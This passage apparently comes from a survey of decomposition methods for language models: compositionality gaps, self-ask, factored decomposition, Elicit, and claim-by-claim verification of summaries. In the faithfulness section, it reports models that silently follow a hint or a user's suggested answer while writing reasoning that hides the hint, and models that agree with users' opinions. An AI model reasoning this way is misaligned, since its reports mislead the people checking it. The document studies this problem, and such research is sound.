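Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models knew more single facts and answered more two-hop questions, but when they could answer both hops separately, they still failed the combined question about as often as smaller models did. On this evidence, a stronger base model knows more but is no better at combining what it knows, so a decomposition tree would help a large model as much as a small one. However, the gap is measured on different questions for each model. A larger model answers both hops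 correctly on more obscure questions, so its gap covers harder cases.

### Self-ask

Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy called self-ask. The worked examples in the prompt begin with the question of whether follow-up questions are needed. The model then writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can give the final answer. For Heartbreak Hotel, it would write a question about who sang the song, answer "Elvis Presley", write a question about when he was born, answer "1935", and finish.

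Least-to-most prompting fixes the whole list of subquestions at the start, whereas in self-ask the model writes each one after it has the previous answer, so the second question can name Elvis Presley. HCH allows this, since Hugh can wait for one answer before he asks the next question. But in self-ask the model writes everything in one text, so the same node splits the question, answers the subquestions and combines the answers, with all its earlier work in its context.

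Press and colleagues report that chain of thought already narrowed the gap, and that self-ask improved on chain of thought. Because the subquestions are easy to pick out in the text, they could also send them to a search engine instead of the model, which raised accuracy further. This replaces the answering node with a tool, but the model still splits the question.

Writing the steps out does not always help. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tested four models that take sound as input. The models had to find the right segment of a recording, work out the question in it, and answer it. A prompt that spelled out these steps raised accuracy on factual questions for all four models, by between 1.9 and 14.6 points, but on maths questions it helped only two of them. The benefit of explicit steps seems to depend on the task and on the base model, as it did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

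### The gap in later models

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again with newer models and a wider range of tasks. These included factual questions (find the birth year of a song's artist), arithmetic (add 100, then double), and word tasks (find the opposite, then translate it into Spanish). They compared many models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each.

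| Models compared | Gap in the weaker or older type | Gap in the stronger or newer type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

In both families the gap shrank as the models grew, which contradicts the finding of Press and colleagues. But it shrank less at larger sizes, and it did not shrink at all between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version, much like the GPT-3 result.

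The two studies also measured somewhat different things. Press and colleagues asked questions in full sentences, while Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten worked pairs without stating the task. Given song titles each followed by a year, for example, the model had to infer that the year was the artist's year of birth. Some failures may therefore come from guessing the task wrong. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell more steeply with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. A gap of 39% is therefore probably too high for a model given a clear question.

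Other measurement errors make the gap look too small. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model may have seen a two-hop question's starting entity and its answer together in its training text. It can then answer correctly without combining the two facts.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) object in *Composition Collapse* that a model can answer a hop correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. If the answer was a lucky guess, a later failure on the full question is wrongly counted as a failure to combine the facts. They kept only the questions for which the model correctly recalled each fact under several wordings. Without this filter, overall failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, depending on the model. Most of the gap remained after this correction.

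### Why one pass loses the second fact

Several experiments have investigated why a model that knows both facts cannot join them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model from scratch on invented facts, so that they knew exactly what it had seen. The training data contained every individual fact but only some of the two-hop combinations. The model learned all the facts. It answered new two-hop questions well when the second fact came from the group used to build the training combinations. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed close to chance, however long training continued.

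A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers traced the failure to the upper ones. The lower layers found the correct intermediate answer. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers also find the final answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, and for many facts they had never learned to. When Zhang and colleagues changed the design so that the intermediate result passed through the same layers a second time, the model did much better on the questions it had failed.

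This suggests why written subquestions help. Once the model has written "Elvis Presley", the question about his birth year is an ordinary one-hop question, and the model can start on it from the bottom layer. Splitting the two hops between two nodes in a tree has the same benefit. Decomposition here makes up for a limit on how much a model can do before it writes anything down, so its success is little evidence about how well the model reasons when it can write.

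More training data and larger models remove this limit slowly. In one test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a model had to follow a link to one of three people and give that person's birth year. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of this small lead disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came with the question. In a similar test in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. The work reviewed in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) also suggests that the second hop is the main difficulty, because as models grow, they get better at finding the intermediate answer but hardly any better at using it.

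### Models that learn to reason before they answer

Between 2022 and 2025, developers began to train models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models break problems into parts within their own text, without needing worked examples. The single-pass baseline therefore now includes much of what least-to-most prompting and self-ask added from outside the model.

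The last two rows of the table above show the effect. With a reasoning budget of 2,000 tokens, o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 improved less over its counterpart. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about the cause because OpenAI does not publish how it built o4-mini and both OpenAI models can use outside tools. Still, this change in training was associated with a larger drop in the gap than the increase from 70 to 405 billion parameters.

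How a model is trained to reason also matters. Yu and colleagues compared models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that knew the facts in their tests about equally well. Qwen3-8B, which was rewarded for verifiable final answers, failed none of 17 questions that required ordering two dates. DeepHermes-3, which was trained to imitate written reasoning, failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, and the two models have different base models. The researchers therefore trained one model in several ways, and rewarding verified answers again beat imitation by a wide margin.

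These tests did not let the models write out their reasoning. When Yu and colleagues allowed it, the failure rate fell by a factor of three to five, so most of the failures again came from answering too early. When they gave one model all the facts in the prompt, it still failed most of the questions whose parts it had answered correctly, so looking facts up would not have been enough.

Longer chains remained hard. Every model Yu and colleagues could test failed at least two thirds of the questions that needed about six facts. Training on chains of one length helped with that length but only a little with longer ones. Qwen3-8B never put two dates in the wrong order, but it failed 13 of 14 questions that asked it to rank a set of about four. A set can be ranked by comparing its members two at a time, so a splitter that broke the ranking into these comparisons would give each node a task it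 does reliably, and only the splitter would need to be more capable.

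## Answering subquestions in isolation (2023)

In self-ask, the model answers each follow-up question with the original question and its own earlier work in view, whereas a copy of Hugh sees only the subquestion he receives. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic compared these two arrangements in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using the same model and questions for both.

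Answering subquestions in isolation was meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Researchers had found that a model often follows a hint in the question, such as the user's own guess, and then writes a chain of thought that justifies the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Anyone who reads that text to check the model will miss what decided the answer. A node that answers its subquestion without seeing the hint cannot follow it, so isolation might help.

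### One context or many

The experiment compared three ways of getting the model to write out its reasoning. The first was ordinary chain of thought. In the second, single-context decomposition, the model writes and answers subquestions one at a time in a single text, much as in self-ask. In the third, factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a fresh context that does not contain the original question.

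One example question asks for the maiden name of the woman married to the NBA's all-time leading scorer. In factored decomposition, which builds a tree with one level of splitting, the model first lists three subquestions, asking who holds the scoring record, who that player's wife is, and what her maiden name is. The last two contain placeholders for the earlier answers. The system sends the first subquestion to a fresh context, which returns LeBron James. The model then fills in his name, and the system sends out the next subquestion. Finally, in a separate call, the model receives the original question, the answer options and all the subquestions with their answers, and picks an option.

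The model came from the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that need several facts or steps. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including for a baseline in which the model saw worked examples and answered directly.

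| Dataset | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Single-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| StrategyQA | 79.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 75.3 |
| Average | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |

Splitting the question lowered accuracy very little as long as the model kept everything in one text. Moving the subquestions to fresh contexts lowered it by 3.8 points, or about 46 of the 1,200 questions. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition did worse than answering directly.

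Some of the loss comes from how the model wrote the subquestions. The prompt included a warning that someone else would answer them without seeing the original problem, so the model should never write "the teacher" without explaining who that was. The model still sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own. When a subquestion got no answer, the model might repeat it instead of adding the missing context. In these cases, the answering node may be able to solve the problem, but the splitting node has failed to explain it. Hugh would also have to write for a reader without context at every level of HCH.

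A subquestion's meaning can also change when the model makes it self-contained. One TruthfulQA question asks when you should watch out for vampires, and one option is that you needn't because they aren't real. In single-context decomposition, the model first asked whether vampires are real. In factored decomposition, it asked whether they exist "according to common folklore and mythology" and repeated that phrase in its other subquestions, so in the fresh contexts it answered questions about stories. The model got the question wrong both ways, choosing "at night" in the single context and "in dark places" in the factored version.

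### Cutting, corrupting and biasing the reasoning

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used three kinds of test to measure faithfulness. In one, they cut off the reasoning after each step and asked the model for its final answer. If the model gives the same answer after reading only a little of its reasoning, the rest probably didn't affect the answer. The test's score is higher when the answer depends on more of the reasoning.

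In another test, they had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the steps after it, then counted how often the final answer changed. The last test biased the prompt, either by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making A the correct option in every worked example. The model never mentioned these biases in the reasoning the team inspected, so a fall in accuracy is a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

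| Test | Chain of thought | Single-context decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the full reasoning (score) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Points lost when every example has answer A | 1.2 | 2.8 | none (gained 2.1) |

Fresh contexts made the most difference when the user suggested a wrong answer. A copy of the model that is asked only when a band formed doesn't receive that suggestion. Calculated by subtraction, accuracy on these questions was about 73% for factored decomposition, 65% for chain of thought and 57% for single-context decomposition. Isolation lowered accuracy on questions without a misleading suggestion but raised it on questions with one. The suggestion still biased some answers, probably because it is included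 in the calls that split the question and pick the final answer.

Isolation explains much less of the result for inserted mistakes. Single-context decomposition accounts for 19 of the 24 points by which factored decomposition beat chain of thought, so most of the gain came from writing the reasoning as questions and answers. The final prompt in factored decomposition also describes the answers to the subquestions as "definitely correct" and instructs the model to defer to them, whereas the final prompts in the other two conditions only request the most likely answer given the reasoning. This difference may have raised the factored scores for both inserted mistakes and shortened reasoning.

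A root that relies on its leaves can also repeat their mistakes. In the transit example, the cost copy passed on a wrong figure because he had no reason to doubt it. Under the test with inserted mistakes, this behaviour counts as faithful. It does not make the final answer more accurate, but it helps a person who reads the reasoning afterwards, because a wrong final answer is more likely to trace back to a visible wrong step.

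Isolation can also hide information by accident. In another test, users introduced themselves as holding some opinion and then asked a related question. A model that ignored the opinion would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and 4.7% with chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not count the higher rate as a gain in faithfulness, because the model had probably just left the user's views out of its subquestions.

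*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tests factored decomposition on three newer models. Its questions describe two people who differ in a trait such as age or disability, and ask something that the description doesn't settle. The main score is the correlation between how much each detail affects the model's answer and how often the model's explanation credits that detail. Factored decomposition raised the score from 0.780 to 0.825 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 0.733 to 0.781 for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 0.622 to 0.717 for Gemma-4-12B, but with only 100 questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap. Luo and colleagues note that the model still sees the whole input when it chooses its subquestions, so a hidden influence can affect the answer through that choice. When they deleted the details that the model's explanation hadn't credited and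 asked again, the number of hidden influences on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 12 to 6, whereas factored decomposition alone did not reduce it.

### Finding the step that fails

Ought valued factored cognition partly because people can supervise reasoning more easily when its steps are explicit. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea in Elicit, Ought's research assistant for academic papers. Developers start with a simple decomposition, run it on papers with known answers, and look for the step that went wrong. They then improve that step, perhaps by splitting it further, and run the system again. Ought built a viewer called ICE that shows the input and output of every call, so developers can trace a wrong answer to its source.

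The starting system had two nodes. A small ranking model picked the paragraph of the paper that seemed most relevant to the question, and text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone. Reppert and colleagues improved this system on three tasks: deciding whether a medical trial used a placebo and describing it; naming a paper's experiments and the groups in each (the trial arms), and reporting how well participants kept to the treatment; and answering questions from QASPER, a dataset about research papers on language processing. The table gives accuracy on papers held back for testing. In its middle column, text-davinci-002 chooses the paragraphs instead of the ranking model.

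| Task | Starting system | Larger model chooses paragraphs | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? (48 cases) | 71% | 65% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo (20) | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| Name the experiments (50) | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Name the trial arms (50) | 55% | 78% | 86% |
| Report adherence (135) | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| QASPER questions (100) | 38% | 55% | 69% |

On the placebo task, performance improved when people redesigned the decomposition, but not when a larger model chose the paragraphs. All 14 trials that the starting system got wrong had used a placebo, but the ranking model had missed the clearest passage about it. Reppert and colleagues considered how they identified placebos themselves and built two branches. One identified the trial arms and asked whether any looked like a placebo. The other asked the question of every paragraph separately, and a fixed rule combined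 the answers.

The traces in ICE showed that almost all the improvement came from asking every paragraph. Whenever the other branch found a placebo arm, it also concluded that participants might have known which arm they were in, and so it returned "unclear". The developers' own account of how they reasoned had produced one useful branch and one useless one, and they could tell them apart because they could read the steps. (Ought later applied the same approach to checking summaries one claim at a time.)

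A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94%, so the 98% is less impressive than it looks. Decomposition helped more with describing placebos, where the same search was right only 10% of the time, but that test had just 20 cases. There is also no fair single-pass baseline. Reppert and colleagues put the paper straight into the prompt and got 69% and 30% on the two parts of the task, but the model could take in only about 4,000 tokens, so much of a long paper was missing.

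On the other two tasks, the way the task was split barely changed. Accuracy rose because text-davinci-002 chose paragraphs better than the small ranking model, and because the prompts now included examples of experts answering similar questions. On QASPER, the better choice of paragraphs added 17 points and the examples added 14. The examples gave the answering node information it lacks in isolation about what the person asking wants. When a paper described compliance as "good" and also gave figures, the node left out the figures until its prompt included the examples.

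Reppert and colleagues also tried to restore lost context by having a model insert explanations from earlier paragraphs, in square brackets, into each paragraph. Compared with using the better selection of paragraphs without these additions, this raised accuracy on naming experiments from 55% to 65%, but lowered it from 78% to 75% on trial arms and from 61% to 54% on adherence. Most passages on adherence already made sense alone, and the additions were distracting.

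The study varied the strength of the base model only at the node that selects paragraphs, and the answering node was text-davinci-002 throughout. For the adherence task, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on examples also chose paragraphs far better than the small ranking model, and about as well as text-davinci-002 did without training. A weaker model can therefore be enough for a narrow job if someone trains it for that job. When people picked the right paragraphs for the adherence task, text-davinci-002 with the original prompt still got only 77% of answers right, so perfect selection would not have fixed everything. The developers had the correct answers whenever they improved a step. Nobody in HCH has those, so Hugh would have to notice a bad split without being told that the final answer is wrong.

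### Isolation and shared context in newer models

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, so their results can't show whether isolation hurts a stronger model's performance less. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested four models under two arrangements. Each model either worked in one context or split the question into roughly independent subtasks, which several copies solved in parallel before another call combined the results. Both arrangements had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes before it answers. The table gives accuracy with a limit of 10,000 tokens on two sets of questions that each require several facts.

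| Model | FRAMES, one context | FRAMES, split | MuSiQue, one context | MuSiQue, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 26.3% | 24.4% | 27.1% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 45.6% | 43.4% | 41.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 54.1% | 33.8% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 65.5% | 42.8% | 41.0% |

Using one context did better than splitting the task in all eight comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny. The choice of model mattered far more. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Qwen3-30B by about 40 points with or without splitting. The loss from splitting didn't shrink steadily as models got stronger, but the models come from different families, so this is weak evidence about the effect of base strength.

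Tran and Kiela explain the advantage of a single context with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that copies write to one another using only C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), where I is mutual information, so the messages contain no more information about the answer than the context does. An ideal reader of the context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. The theorem doesn't cover real models, which may overlook or misread parts of the context. It also ignores the computation needed to work out an answer, which HCH relies on extra copies to do.

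A fixed limit on total thinking is therefore better for measuring the loss from splitting than the gain HCH could get from more labour. The results at different limits give a hint about that gain. When the limit rose from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, average accuracy in one context rose only from 41.8% to 42.6%, while the split version rose from 36.9% to 39.9%, narrowing the gap from 4.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

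Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3-30B to compare a single context with a chain of calls that pass messages forward. The single context did better when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain did better at 70%. When they only added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single context still did better. Xu and colleagues describe the opposite extreme in their work on long texts, where the parts depend on each other so much that the combiner would need nearly the whole input.

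A long record of a model's own work can also be a burden. *RobotUse* (2026) tested a robot-control system on 40 tasks, with three attempts at each. In one version, a separate copy of the model handled each subgoal and sent back a short report. In the other, one model did everything in a single conversation. The version with separate copies succeeded in 45.0% of attempts and the single conversation in 40.8%, a difference of five attempts out of 120, which could easily be chance. The single conversation also used 4.9 times as many tokens, which is a much clearer difference.

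## Factored verification of summaries (2023)

When Ought's developers improved Elicit, people read through the model's steps to find the one that had failed. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023), who work at Elicit, used language models to do the checking, so that they could measure how often models hallucinate when summarizing academic papers. They count a claim in a summary as a hallucination if the source text doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. For example, if a source describes how a public transport policy works but doesn't state its aim, a summary that says the policy aims at sustainability contains a hallucination.

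### One call per claim

In factored verification, the model first lists every claim in the summary. It then gets each claim in a separate call, together with the source, and judges whether the source supports it. For this step, George and Stuhlmüller used the base version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and recorded the probability it gave to the word "Yes". ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) did not provide probabilities, so they had it write out its reasoning and then answer yes or no, which they counted as 1 or 0.

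The system multiplies the results for a summary's n claims, so P(summary) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ. It flags the summary as hallucinated if this product falls below a threshold. George and Stuhlmüller set the threshold using the products for faithful and hallucinated summaries in 1,000 practice items. Their paper states the rule backwards, so as written it flags summaries above the threshold, which are the ones most likely to be correct.

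Multiplying the claims' probabilities uses the same formula as compounding error, and it assumes that claims are right or wrong independently. It also penalizes length. If the model gives each true claim a probability of 95%, a faithful summary with two claims scores 90% and one with ten claims scores 60%. With ChatGPT's yes-or-no verdicts, a single wrong "no" marks the whole summary as unfaithful.

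George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with two summaries, one of which contains a subtle hallucination. The table gives accuracy on 4,000 test items. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Chain of thought | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| Factored verification | 71.2% | 76.2% |

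Factoring raised ChatGPT's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4's by 0.7. GPT-4's gain is 28 items out of 4,000 and could be chance. With factoring, ChatGPT trailed GPT-4 by 5 points instead of 14.3, as one would expect if extra calls can replace some but not all of a stronger model's ability.

The comparison has some flaws. ChatGPT reasoned in writing about each claim, while GPT-4 gave a probability without any reasoning, so the method may help GPT-4 more than the table suggests. ChatGPT's first two scores come from HaluEval's creators, who used a different sample. GPT-4's 30.9% is worse than guessing, which George and Stuhlmüller suspect is due to a quirk of the prompt.

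They also had ChatGPT list and check all the claims in one call, which scored 63.3%. So about 2 of the 10 points came from breaking the summary into claims and about 8 from checking the claims in separate calls. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, separate calls lowered accuracy. This is probably because a claim and its source usually contain everything the checker needs, whereas a subquestion often lacks context from the original question.

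### Using the critiques to revise

George and Stuhlmüller then asked whether the verdicts could improve the summaries. They took 200 real queries from Elicit and had models summarize eight abstracts for each, with citations. To save money, they treated each sentence as a claim, checked only sentences with citations, and showed the checker only the cited abstracts.

The checker also wrote a critique of each unsupported sentence. In one summary, the model wrote that some family doctors had secured shorter waiting times for their patients. The checker pointed out that the abstract only mentioned investigating this question and gave no result. The model then revised its summary using all the critiques. The table gives the average number of hallucinations that the method reported per summary.

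| Model | Before revision | After revision | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 45% |
| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.43 | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 0.93 | 0.735 | 21% |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 | 1.86 | 21% |

Here the stronger model in each family gained more, the reverse of the HaluEval result. Revision demands more of a model than a verdict does, because it also has to explain the mistake and correct it without making a new one. But the same method both found the errors and scored the revisions, so part of the fall may not be real. George and Stuhlmüller's appendix separates the models' roles:

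| Summaries by | Judge | No revision | After ChatGPT's critiques | After GPT-4's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 1.55 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.84 | 0.37 | not reported |

With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4's critiques worked far better than ChatGPT's. With ChatGPT as judge, ChatGPT's critiques of its own summaries worked better than GPT-4's. Each judge favoured revisions that fixed the errors it would have flagged itself. The judges also disagreed about which model wrote the better original summaries. The finding that stronger models gain more therefore depends on the judge, and only ChatGPT judged the Claude summaries.

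As a baseline, GPT-4 critiqued its whole summary at once and then revised it. This made things worse, raising the count from 1.55 to 2.13. The starting count is higher than the 1.26 in the main results because GPT-4 was the only judge here, while the main results average over two judges. (By the appendix's rows, that average should be about 1.20, which would make GPT-4's fall 42%.) GPT-4's claim-by-claim critiques lowered the count from the same 1.55 to 0.51. This is the best evidence in the paper for splitting up the checking, although the baseline prompt also demanded "VERY harsh" feedback, which may have caused needless changes.

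George and Stuhlmüller checked about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they estimated the true number of hallucinations at two thirds of the reported number, both before and after revision. This assumes that revision removes false alarms and real errors at the same rate. For GPT-4, the reported number fell from 1.26 to 0.69. Two thirds of 1.26 is 0.84 real errors, which leaves 0.42 false alarms. If revision removed all the false alarms, real errors fell by only 18%, to 0.69. If it removed none of them, real errors fell by 68%, to 0.27.

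Elicit hired contractors without expert knowledge to evaluate claims in summaries, and they agreed with one another on only 38% of the unsupported ones. Many of the errors were slight, such as exaggerating a finding or citing two abstracts for a claim that only one supports. George and Stuhlmüller suggest training a model on its own revised summaries and repeating the process. This would resemble iterated amplification, with checking as the step that improves on the model. Errors that the checker misses would stay in the training data in every round.

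### Checking an answer without a source

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), published at about the same time, applies nearly the same method to answers that a model gives from memory. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers these questions, and revises the draft. For example, a model listed Hillary Clinton when asked for politicians born in New York. It then answered "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born, and dropped her from the final list.

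Dhuliawala and colleagues varied how much context the model had when it answered the test questions. In the joint version, it wrote the questions and answers in one call, with the draft in its context. In the two-step version, it answered all the questions in a second call that didn't include the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate call.

The base model was Llama 65B. Without checking, 17% of the names it listed for questions like the one about New York were correct. This rose to 29% with the joint version, 32% with the factored version and 36% with the two-step version. On a harder set of list questions, precision rose from 12% to 15%, 22% and 21% respectively. Hiding the draft helped on both sets, since a model tends to repeat earlier mistakes that are in its prompt. Giving each question its own call made no consistent further difference.

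Individual questions were much easier for the model than the list, and it correctly answered about 70% of those about its listed names. The two percentages measure different skills, because finding people born in a city is harder than recalling where a given person was born, and checking can exploit this difference. Wording also mattered, since the model tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not the claim was true.

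An automatic checker scored biographies by the share of facts it could support from Wikipedia. The factored version raised Llama's score from 55.9% to 63.7%, and a further call that compared each answer with the draft raised it to 71.4%. ChatGPT scored 58.7% in one pass, so many calls to a weaker model beat one call to a stronger one on this measure. But checking mostly removed facts instead of supplying them. Llama's biographies shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, with about 9 correct in both cases, while ChatGPT's had 34.7 facts, about 20 of them correct. Perplexity, which looks facts up, remained better on very rare subjects. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that a model's own abilities limit what it can gain by checking itself.

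### When smaller claims help the checker

The HaluEval result raised the question of whether splitting a text mainly helps weak checkers. *MiniCheck* (2024) offers some evidence that it does. It reports that splitting claims into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller models trained to check facts, at two to four times the cost.

Hu, Long and Wang tested this systematically in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024). Their system splits a text, searches for evidence on each piece, has a checker score each piece, and combines the scores. They used splitting prompts from three earlier systems, which produced averages of 2.6 to 3.9 pieces per Wikipedia claim and 5.1 to 8.7 per ChatGPT response. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts.

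| Checker and material | Unsplit | Coarsest split | Middle split | Finest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck-7B, Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B, ChatGPT responses | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ChatGPT responses | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On Wikipedia claims, two of the three ways of splitting helped the weak checker, AlignScore, and all three hurt the strong one, MiniCheck-7B. On ChatGPT responses, MiniCheck-7B was the weaker checker and gained a little from two of the splits. The stronger checker, GPT-4o-mini, gained from the coarsest split but lost a lot from the finest. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak checkers and hurts strong ones. The small gains are uncertain because the ChatGPT set had only 184 items.

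They explain the pattern with a formula. Let A(k) be the checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, and let splitting reduce the complexity from k₀ to k₁. Let e be the chance that the search for evidence misleads the checker on an unsplit text, and E the larger combined error from splitting the text and searching once for each piece. The gain from splitting is

A(k₁) × (1 − E) − A(k₀) × (1 − e).

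Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak checker is right 60% of the time on whole texts and 80% on pieces, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 68%. If a strong checker goes from 88% to 92%, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from about 84% to 78%, because the extra errors outweigh its small gain from easier questions. Hu and colleagues did not measure e or E, and the formula does not account for a checker's own mistakes compounding over the pieces. In factored verification, the checker already has the source and does not need to search, which removes one disadvantage of splitting.

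The formula also predicts that splitting helps more with longer texts. To test this, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o split texts of one to nine sentences into a fixed number of pieces. For single sentences, the F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 with six pieces and fell back to 0.62 with nine.

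Some of the loss came from bad splits, which left out context, repeated facts, or changed the meaning. When a model looked for and repaired such errors in the finest split, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT responses rose from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above its score without splitting. A strong checker can therefore benefit from splitting if the splitter is good enough.

Better splitting doesn't make up for a weak checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) found that checkers differ in the size of claim they judge most confidently. Llama 3 8B was most confident with single facts, and T5-3B, a small fine-tuned model, with about four facts at a time. Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to stop splitting, using the checker's confidence as the reward. Llama 3 70B split the claims and Llama 3 8B checked them.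 On claims written by Perplexity, accuracy rose by 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ChatGPT's more complicated claims, the checker became more confident but not reliably more accurate. In one test with four facts per claim, its accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 under older splitting methods. Lu and colleagues call this a "bucket effect", in which the weakest component limits the system. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) likewise reports that retrieval and checking still limit its results after better splitting.

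### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

Splitting a claim into subquestions can help some models and hurt later ones. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of numerical claims, reports that splitting gave a 31.6% improvement for models trained to judge whether evidence supports a statement. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) tested reasoning models on numerical claims and found that splitting lowered performance, because some subquestions drew the model towards side issues. Sampling several attempts at the whole claim already covered its different aspects.

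Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared newer judges on two kinds of faulty answer. Those from TruthfulQA contain misconceptions, and those from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, omit half of what the reference answer covers. The judge either assessed the answer as a whole, split the answer into claims, or split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

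| Judge | TruthfulQA, whole | TruthfulQA, answer split | ASQA, whole | ASQA, answer split | ASQA, reference split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 81.0 | 71.5 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 72.0 | 56.5 | 93.3 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0 | 96.3 | 69.8 | 55.0 | 86.8 |

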